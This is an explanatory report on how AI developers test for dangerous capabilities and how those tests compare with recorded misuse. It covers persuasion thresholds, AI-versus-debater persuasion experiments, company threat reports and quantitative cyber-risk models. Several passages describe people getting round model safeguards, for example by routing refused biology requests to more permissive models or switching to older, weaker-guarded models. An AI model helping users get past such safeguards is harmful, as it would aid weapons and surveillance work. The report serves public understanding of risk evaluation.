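These tests were easier to repeat than the GPT-4o experiments, but they were less direct measures of the harm because none of the four checked whether anyone's opinion changed. A rater can admire an argument without being persuaded by it, and a trick that works on GPT-4o may not work on a person. OpenAI was still using human raters to test persuasion when it released o3-mini, a smaller model, shortly before it dropped the category.

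### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI gave several reasons for the change in April 2025. Its rules already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated misuse, including influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and cited its work on technical standards and state laws for showing where digital content came from. It also said the framework covered only risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria.

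OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The severity requirement had barely changed since 2023, though a manipulated election might not meet it, at least not measurably. Propaganda is old and usually works slowly, so persuasion also fits poorly with the newer conditions that a harm be new and either immediate or irreversible.

The revision also removed the "Low" and "Medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. Neither GPT-4o nor o1 had tested above "Medium" for persuasion, so dropping the category did not lift any safeguard that those results had triggered.

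Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights manipulated media, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said it ignored context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern in which companies give a risk lower priority just as their models approach it.

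An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change anonymously. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because the risk is hard to test for before release and harder to define than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A chatbot uses much the same ability to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory as to talk someone into it.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argued that OpenAI should still track it. He also objected that OpenAI had not even made it a Research Category. The second objection is stronger, because if persuasion was too hard to test, it was an obvious candidate for that list of risks needing further study.

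### Google adds what OpenAI removed

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its safety framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The company told Axios it had developed new tests that included human participants.

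In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to material without AI, an AI that had been explicitly steered, or an AI that had not. It then measured their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. The study examined both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model attempts it). Google DeepMind still called its threshold "exploratory".

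Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps harmful manipulation as one of three areas of misuse, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It introduces a lower warning level for risks that are significant but less than severe. Google has set such levels for CBRN weapons and risks from automated AI research and misalignment, but not yet for manipulation. A persuasive model that fell short of Google's highest threshold would therefore not trigger the framework's formal safeguards.

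OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it too calls its approach exploratory. Its main framework, still in use in September 2026, leaves out persuasion. Two leading developers therefore name the risk, but neither claims to have a settled way of measuring it.

### AI against champion debaters

Researchers at Oxford, AISI and other institutions ran the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, with four experiments, 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They reported the results in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June.

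In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

One group of human persuaders consisted of debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Another group consisted of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversation.

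| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers estimated individual results for 275 people in the first two experiments, and none did better than the AI's average.

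The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Claims seemed to help whether or not they were true, and participants were very poor at telling which ones were false.

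The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was a little over three times as large as the canvassers'; in the June version of the preprint, the ratio was nearly three.

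These results go well beyond OpenAI's old description of "Medium", which covered conversation with an ordinary person. They also cast doubt on OpenAI's reason for keeping o1 below "High", which was that the model did not outperform the best human writers. Champion debaters are a comparable standard, and AI has now beaten them. No one yet knows whether AI is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".

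Newer models may not explain the whole change, because OpenAI's tests may have missed some of what its models could already do. The six models in the experiments included ChatGPT-4o, and the researchers told every model in the opinion experiments to use the information-heavy approach that had worked best in earlier research.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they didn't detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

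The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, and fourteen minutes of attention is hard to get from someone who isn't being paid. Friends, doctors and politicians people already trust might be more persuasive than debaters, and speech might favour humans more than text does. Giving away part of £1 is real behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how someone would vote.

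### What influence operations have achieved

Reported influence operations have been much less dramatic. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel in three months. The operators had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text, invent biographies for fake accounts and debug code. None of the operations scored above 2 on a six-step scale of how far an operation spreads, and OpenAI saw no sign that its models had meaningfully enlarged the operations' audiences.

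Anthropic described a more automated case in 2025. A commercial operation ran more than 100 fake accounts and used Claude to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the content went viral.

Developers can only report the operations they find, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to find. Likes and shares don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Both reports are older than most of the models in the experiments, so they cannot show what operators have achieved with those models.

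The operators mostly used models to produce posts and manage accounts, which saves labour, whereas the AI that beat the debaters in the experiments held long private conversations. The fake accounts' small audiences are therefore weak evidence that such conversations would fail to persuade people.

Still, the two kinds of evidence are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies much more than how persuasive each message is. Suppose an operation held conversations with 1,000 people and moved each by 12.9 points, for a total of 12,900 points. A video that moved a million viewers by 0.05 points each would total 50,000 points. (The audience sizes and the video's effect are invented.) AI lowers the cost of holding more conversations, but the operator still has to get past the platforms' checks on fake accounts and find people willing to talk.

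This obstacle matters less to anyone who already has an audience. A political party has contact lists, and a company with a popular chatbot has users who start the conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could give more influence to such organisations, including the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. Counting fake accounts would not measure this kind of influence.

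### Whether OpenAI was right to stop

The case for OpenAI's decision is stronger than its critics acknowledged in 2025. The influence operations the company had caught had small audiences, and even a high score on its o1 tests would have been little evidence that a model could help them reach more people. Investigators who monitor a released model can at least see what its users are trying to do. The later finding that most of the persuasive effect fades within months also makes sudden, irreversible harm less likely.

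Persuasion was one of the few risks for which OpenAI could have checked its test results against actual misuse. Influence operations are far more common than biological attacks, and OpenAI was already investigating them. The 2023 category also included deception and social engineering, which are used in fraud, and investigators can count what fraud victims lose. If OpenAI had kept testing each new model in the same way, researchers could have compared the scores with how people used those models.

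The o1 tests would have been a poor basis for a longer series because they did not measure changes of opinion. Experiments like those for GPT-4o would have been better, though slower and more expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues supplied some of the missing data, but they tested six models over seven months and did not track how influence operations used them. A longer series might even have vindicated OpenAI by showing that its models became steadily more persuasive while the operations that used them still failed to find an audience.

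## The published record of misuse, set against what was tested

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, but covert influence campaigns are still the most common kind of case in its reports on misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such reports, describing operations they have found and, where they can, shut down. The reports are the main public evidence of what people do with the models, so they are one way to check whether developers test for the right dangers.

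### What the threat reports contain

The most detailed published account of misuse is Anthropic's report of September 2026, which is 154 pages long, according to Salon. Anthropic describes operations in seven areas that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes ten cases of surveillance, nine of influence operations, six of cyberattacks or support for them, six of work on conventional weapons such as missiles and drones, five of biological research, and only one scam. The seventh area is illicit distillation, in which the report describes seven Chinese AI companies secretly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train rival models.

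OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. It had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Four of its reports contain 22 case studies in total: the June 2025 report of the same title, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Going by OpenAI's headings, 13 of the 22 were influence operations, one combined influence with social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), four were scams, two were cyber operations, one was a deceptive employment scheme, and one was an operation that OpenAI calls "virtual targeting".

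Google writes mostly about cyberattacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that attackers were using AI to speed up reconnaissance, social engineering and malware writing. The May edition drew on misuse of Google's Gemini models, the group's own research, and break-ins that Google's Mandiant security teams had investigated, so Google can see some attacks from the victim's side. Another edition, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, covers the misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

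Anthropic has also published one analysis with a clear total, covering 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, puts the share that used AI for offensive tools such as malware at 67.3 per cent, or about 560 accounts. This is a proportion of known offenders in one area, which the collections of case studies can't provide.

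Sources outside the AI companies have different weaknesses. Police forces count complaints of fraud and hacking whether or not the offender used AI, and victims usually can't tell. Public databases of AI incidents cover every company's models, but they depend on voluntary reports. Unless an investigator identifies the model behind a crime, nobody can compare the crime with that model's test results.

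### Reported harms and tested harms

The table sets the two companies' cases against the capability thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Kind of misuse | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, four reports | Who has a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | 0 | Neither |
| Influence operations | 9 | 14 | Google DeepMind |
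| Illicit distillation | 7 | 0 | Neither |
| Cyberattacks | 6 | 2 | Both |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | Neither |
| Biological research with possible weapons uses | 5 | 0 | Both |
| Scams | 1 | 4 | Neither |
| Sexual deepfakes | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Other | 0 | 2 | Neither |

Of Anthropic's 44 cases, 24 are in areas where neither framework has a threshold. Only two of OpenAI's 22 cases are in an area that OpenAI tracks, and both are cyber operations. Many developers test for automated AI research, but it barely appears in the published record of misuse. Anthropic does say that Alibaba used Claude to help build the systems it uses to develop its own models.

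The companies choose which cases to describe, so the counts don't measure how common each kind of misuse is. Cases also vary greatly in size. The zeros for sexual deepfakes (fake intimate images of real people) are especially misleading. Anthropic's seven areas don't include them, and people make them with image generators, while Claude mainly produces text.

Part of the mismatch may come from how companies identify risks. Ziosi and colleagues call existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and say most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

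### Why common harms have no threshold

Developers mostly leave common harms out of their dangerous-capability tests on purpose, because they reserve thresholds for rare and very severe ones. OpenAI's criteria, for example, exclude harms that existing tools could cause, and require thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company handles other abuse through usage rules, monitoring and account bans.

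Anthropic's one scam case fits this reasoning well. A Chinese company built more than 20 dating apps, filled them with characters played by Claude, and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. If 25,000 people had each lost $100, an invented figure, the losses would have totaled $2.5 million. The operation would have had to be 40,000 times larger to cause $100 billion in losses.

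A capability test would also have helped little here. Models have been able to hold flirtatious conversations for years, and Anthropic says the operation used no new technique. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed that the operator was deceiving its customers. Investigators could find the fraud by looking at the whole operation, which a test of the model would not have covered.

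The reasoning is less convincing for surveillance. A consultant used Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The system writes a dossier on any phone number an operator requests, without requiring a warrant. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Repression can hurt thousands of people, but gradually, and nobody can say how much of the harm came from a particular piece of software.

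The model's ability also matters more for surveillance than for the dating scam. According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. A test could measure how much of an analyst's work a new model can do, and the result would probably change from one model to the next.

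Anthropic has already built tests based on one kind of reported misuse. Alongside the September report, its Frontier Red Team developed evaluations of how well models can do conventional weapons work, such as engineering a drone to hit a moving target, and how well they can locate people from fragments of information. Anthropic says models are consistently improving at these tasks. It has also introduced filters for requests about weapons development and powerful explosives.

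### The biological cases

Anthropic has published five cases as evidence that people might be misusing Claude to develop biological weapons. As far as it knows, no AI company had published such evidence before. The people in these cases are working scientists who got around the controls that keep Claude out of certain countries. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

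One case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research.

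Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical.

In a third case, a user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports for a national research programme. The filters are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, so by design they let most of the toxin work through.

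These cases are good evidence that trained people with laboratories and state funding want to use these models and will hide their identities to do so. The filters had some effect, since the bird flu researcher had to use weaker models.

The five cases are poor evidence about novices, the group that the lower thresholds for biological risk mainly concern. None of the cases involves a novice, but that may be because the filters stopped novices at their first question, or because few tried. In one 30-day search, Anthropic looked for activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like that would not find a lone amateur in a country where Anthropic offers its service.

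The cases are also poor evidence about uplift. Opus 5 probably saved the grant applicant a lot of time, but nobody knows whether the proposal was any good or whether an experiment followed. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher received only clerical help, but this is based on its own judgment, without a comparison group. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

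Some descriptions of the report went further. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots", although it also says that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel argues that nobody can now doubt that some people will try to misuse AI. This is clearly true of hacking and fraud, but in biology Anthropic found only research that could have been either legitimate or harmful. Stiefel is also encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the cases it describes, but a list of detected cases cannot show how many Anthropic missed, and one of these operators returned almost at once.

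### What companies miss and what they leave out

To check a test against the record of misuse, a researcher would need to know how much harm people did with each model. A company can see only part of what happens on its own service and nothing that happens elsewhere. The platform in the mosquito-borne virus case hid its users' requests by sending them through a service that keeps no record of them. The grant application on the smallpox family came through one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

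Even when a company can read a request, it may not recognise it as misuse. OpenAI says a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text or building a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each developer may see only part of the operation.

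Companies also know little about the results of misuse. Anthropic says it cannot follow an influence operation once the campaign goes live. The offenders' own accounts are unreliable. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused.

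Almost all misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, goes unseen. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not shut it down. Anthropic did accidentally see some requests meant for a competitor's model. It says the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, had asked for an analysis of camera footage that tracked a single person.

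Companies then choose which cases to publish. Because Anthropic prefers notable and novel cases, it would tend to leave out common scams that use familiar methods. Its threat intelligence team exists to stop offenders rather than to estimate how many there are. Anthropic lists the team's work among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

The analysis of 832 banned accounts avoids some of this selection, but the number of bans depends on how hard a company looks for misuse. Anthropic has since used the analysis to improve its detection, so it could ban more accounts next year even if misuse stayed the same.

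Finally, the reports rarely establish what the offender would have done without AI. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The group already had the hardware and relevant expertise. It test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The group might otherwise have hired engineers, used another model or given up, and Claude's uplift would be different in each case.

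### When a correct warning prevents the harm

Developers put the strongest safeguards on the models that score highest on dangerous-capability tests. If those safeguards work, they prevent the misuse that would have confirmed the test result. The invented numbers below show how this can make a good test seem to predict misuse poorly.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Low | High |
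| People who attempt misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who would succeed without safeguards | 2% | 10% |
| Successes without safeguards | 20 | 100 |
| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | 0% | 90% |
| Successes that actually happen | 20 | 10 |

The test correctly rated the newer model as more dangerous, but people did twice as much harm with the older one. A researcher who compared scores with recorded harm would conclude that the test had ranked the models in the wrong order. Some of the 900 people the safeguards stopped might also switch to the older model. If half did, and 2 per cent of those succeeded, successful misuses of the older model would rise from 20 to 29.

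A researcher who knew that the safeguards stopped exactly 90 per cent of attempts could correct for them by dividing the ten successes by 0.1, which gives 100. But if the researcher knew only that the figure was between 80 and 98 per cent, the corrected number could be anywhere from 50 to 500.

For rare harms, correcting the figures is not enough to judge whether a test was right. Suppose only ten people try to use the newer model for a biological attack. Safeguards cut each person's chance of success from 10 to 1 per cent if the test was right, and from 2 to 0.2 per cent if it was a false alarm. The chance of seeing no successful attack is then about 90 per cent if the test was right and 98 per cent if it was a false alarm. Someone who began with even odds that the test was right, and then saw no successful attack, should still put the probability at 48 per cent.

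Something like this may explain why Fable and Mythos are missing from Anthropic's cyber cases. The distillation cases provide clearer evidence that safeguards affect which models offenders use. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of the safeguards. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

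People outside the AI service can also prevent the misuse that would confirm a test's warning. Google reported in May 2026 that it found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. The exploit is still evidence of what AI can do, but a count of victims would not include it.

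Records of attempted misuse would be more useful than records of successful misuse. Developers already have filters that flag dangerous requests, and they could publish how many the filters blocked on each model and how many of those a human reviewer judged malicious. These figures would miss people who never tried because they expected a refusal, but would show whether more people seek dangerous help from models with higher test scores.

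### Nine predictions about a first attack

Someone who explains an event afterwards can choose the test results that fit it. Predictions published in advance remove much of that freedom. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich (Belfer Center, October 2026), makes nine predictions, intended to be falsifiable, about how the first major terrorist attack with AI may happen, whether cyber, biological or chemical. The predictions draw on a study of how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. The paper also describes two hypothetical scenarios.

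The predictions describe how an attack would happen, so nobody can score them until there is one. Judges would then first have to agree that the attack was "major" and that AI enabled it. The second could be difficult, because they would need to know what the attackers could have done without AI. It would help to settle the criteria now, before anyone knows which answer would favour the predictions.

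Nine correct predictions about one attack would also be less impressive than nine about separate events. If the nine predictions were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, the chance of getting at least eight right by luck would be about 2 per cent. But predictions about a single attack are probably related. For instance, if the attackers used an open-weight model, several predictions about the developer's safeguards might all come true or all fail.

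If investigators could identify the model used in an attack, they could also check the developer's tests. They could see from its system card whether the developer had judged it capable of giving that kind of help. If the developer had released the model without special safeguards because it scored poorly, and the model then proved essential to the attack, this would be strong evidence against the tests. If the developer had correctly rated the model as dangerous and the attackers got past its safeguards, the safeguards would have failed rather than the tests.

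## Turning a test score into an estimate of harm

A developer may know that its new model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles without knowing how much damage criminals would do with it. Some researchers try to estimate this with a quantitative risk model, a calculation that combines test scores, data on past crimes and expert judgment. For one kind of attack, the basic formula is:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

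The test score affects the estimate only indirectly, through experts' judgments of how an AI model with that score would change each of the four numbers in the formula.

### An invented example

Suppose 50 criminal groups each try to break into 20 small companies a year. They succeed 5 per cent of the time, and each success costs the victim $400,000. The expected harm is 50 × 20 × 0.05 × $400,000, or $20 million a year.

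A new AI model then scores 60 per cent on a hacking benchmark where the previous best score was 40. Experts think that each group using it would make 25 attempts a year and succeed 7 per cent of the time. They also expect ten new groups to take up this kind of crime, bringing the total to 60, and they leave the damage per success at $400,000. Expected harm rises to 60 groups × 25 attempts × 0.07 × $400,000, or $42 million a year.

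The number of new groups is the least certain of these estimates because it depends on people who have not yet committed the crime. The table varies only that number.

| New groups | Expected harm per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35 million | $15 million |
| 10 | $42 million | $22 million |
| 150 | $140 million | $120 million |
| 450 | $350 million | $330 million |

The benchmark score is the same in every row, but the largest increase is 22 times the smallest.

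Errors in the four numbers also multiply. If each number could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about nine. But if the experts are too pessimistic by a factor of three about all four numbers, the estimate is 81 times too high.

### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

The nonprofit SaferAI first tried to link one benchmark to one number in such a formula, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Its researchers and several outside experts then built nine complete risk models, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

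The nine scenarios range from an amateur who tricks companies into paying invoices to the wrong account, to a leading state's spy unit that steals weapons designs. The rest cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. The researchers preferred attacks that were already common and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

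The scenario they describe most fully is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are criminal groups, each with about ten people and about $1 million. The researchers estimated that, without useful AI, ten such groups would each make 200 attempts a year with a 6.4 per cent chance of success, and each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. They calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as 60 per cent for getting into the network and 65 per cent for moving through it.

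To account for AI, the researchers chose two benchmarks from about two dozen. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers gave the experts the hardest task an AI could do, rather than a percentage score, and asked them to assume it could also do all the easier ones. The experts then estimated each number in the formula again.

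The researchers used a rough method to convert a real score into a "hardest task". They had an AI model rank 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and an expert checked part of the ranking. The best agent they knew of had solved five tasks, whose ranks (3, 5, 29, 35 and 41) add up to 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

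Some parts of an attack had no suitable benchmark. The researchers used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays the ransom, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an AI could help encrypt the victim's files. They acknowledge that neither of their two benchmarks is ideal for ransom negotiations.

### How the experts made their estimates

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. The experts considered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For each number they estimated, at each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. The full scenario could require 50 such sets of estimates from each person.

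The experts disagreed about how many new criminals AI would attract. Some pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is not technical. LockBit, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that was good at hacking would be any good at negotiating a ransom.

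Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same estimate no matter how hard a task the AI could do.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and one human expert looked for implausible results. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human ones. The simulated estimates of the chances of completing each step were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average. The simulated estimates of the numbers of groups and attempts and the cost of an attack were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

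### The size of the spread

To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly picks a value for each number from one expert's range and multiplies the values together. The table shows the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario after 100,000 rounds. "Low" is the value that 5 per cent of the results fell below, and "high" is the value that 5 per cent exceeded.

| | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025, low | With the AI of late 2025, high |
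|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 4 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 71 | 588 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65 million | $0.28 million | $1.8 million |
| Total harm per year | $102 million | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion |

The high total is about 200 times the low one. For an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

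The wide spread comes partly from poor data on ordinary ransomware. Victims and criminals publish little reliable information, so the researchers' range for the recovery cost without AI was already $0.3 million to $1.5 million. Better data would narrow the estimates even if nobody learned anything more about AI.

In seven of the nine scenarios, average harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. This is weak evidence that AI makes most cyberattacks worse, because the researchers had left out attacks where they expected little effect. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the harm. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their estimates also had narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI. This removed some of the highest values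 and lowered the average, so at least part of the apparent reduction came from the method.

The risk models also leave out safeguards and any new defences. Murray and colleagues suggest including the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. In the invented example above, if only one in five attackers got past the safeguards, the increase in harm would fall from $22 million to $4.4 million. The original $20 million in harm would remain, because the criminals who didn't get past the safeguards would carry on without the AI.

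### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Most safety benchmarks provide much less information about harm than these risk models need. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them, including many tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests or produces biased answers. It found that 166 (79 per cent) relied only or mainly on the share of tests a model passed or failed, a measure that can count a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

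The review also criticises researchers for presenting these shares as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, usually without a margin of error. A model that fails 5 per cent of a benchmark's questions may fail more or less often in use, because the questions people ask differ from those in the test.

To correct for this, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations:

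calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from one benchmark, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below shows the formula's results for their figures.

| Kind of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Answered, per million requests |
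|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The paper gives about 11,500 and 1,200 for the last two rows. These figures do not follow from its formula, and they put violence ahead of sexual content. With the correct arithmetic, the model answers nearly six times as many sexual requests as violent ones, although it refuses a larger share of the sexual requests.

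The calculation is useful for common requests, but it estimates how many of them a model answers, not how much harm results. It would also work poorly for biological weapons, because a sample of ordinary conversations might contain no requests from would-be attackers, and an attacker who did make one would probably disguise it.

### Stating which attacker a test represents

All the numbers in a risk model must describe the same kind of attacker. An analyst who multiplied the number of amateur hackers by the success rate of professionals would get a meaningless answer. SaferAI avoids this by assigning each scenario an attacker from a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most capable states.

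Developers are often less explicit. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that they frequently leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or describe them inconsistently. The project proposes that evaluators record six things about the attacker before they begin a test:

- technical skill
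- prior knowledge of the field
- the size and organisation of the group
- equipment and facilities
- money
- time available

Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. Once evaluators had written down the profile, they could not easily dismiss a worrying result by saying that the test represented an unrealistically strong attacker. The proposal is mainly for developers of open-weight models, because they cannot withdraw a model after release.

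A profile would also make existing results easier to interpret. For example, the novices in Active Site's trial were given a laboratory. An analyst who uses their success rate in a risk model should therefore count only novice attackers who already have a laboratory.

### The dispute over explicit numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree and correct each other. A developer that says only that a risk is "low" gives critics much less to examine. The researchers also argue that a company cannot judge whether its safeguards are sufficient without estimating how much they reduce the risk. They point out that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment.

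The objection is that the numbers are guesses that look like measurements. Someone may quote the $102 million without the range, or forget that a chatbot supplied many of the estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any number in their formula. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and recommend using the estimates for broad comparisons, such as deciding which risks to work on first.

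A range that reflects the real uncertainty may be too wide to guide a release decision. A company willing to accept at most $500 million of expected harm could not tell from a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion whether to release its model.

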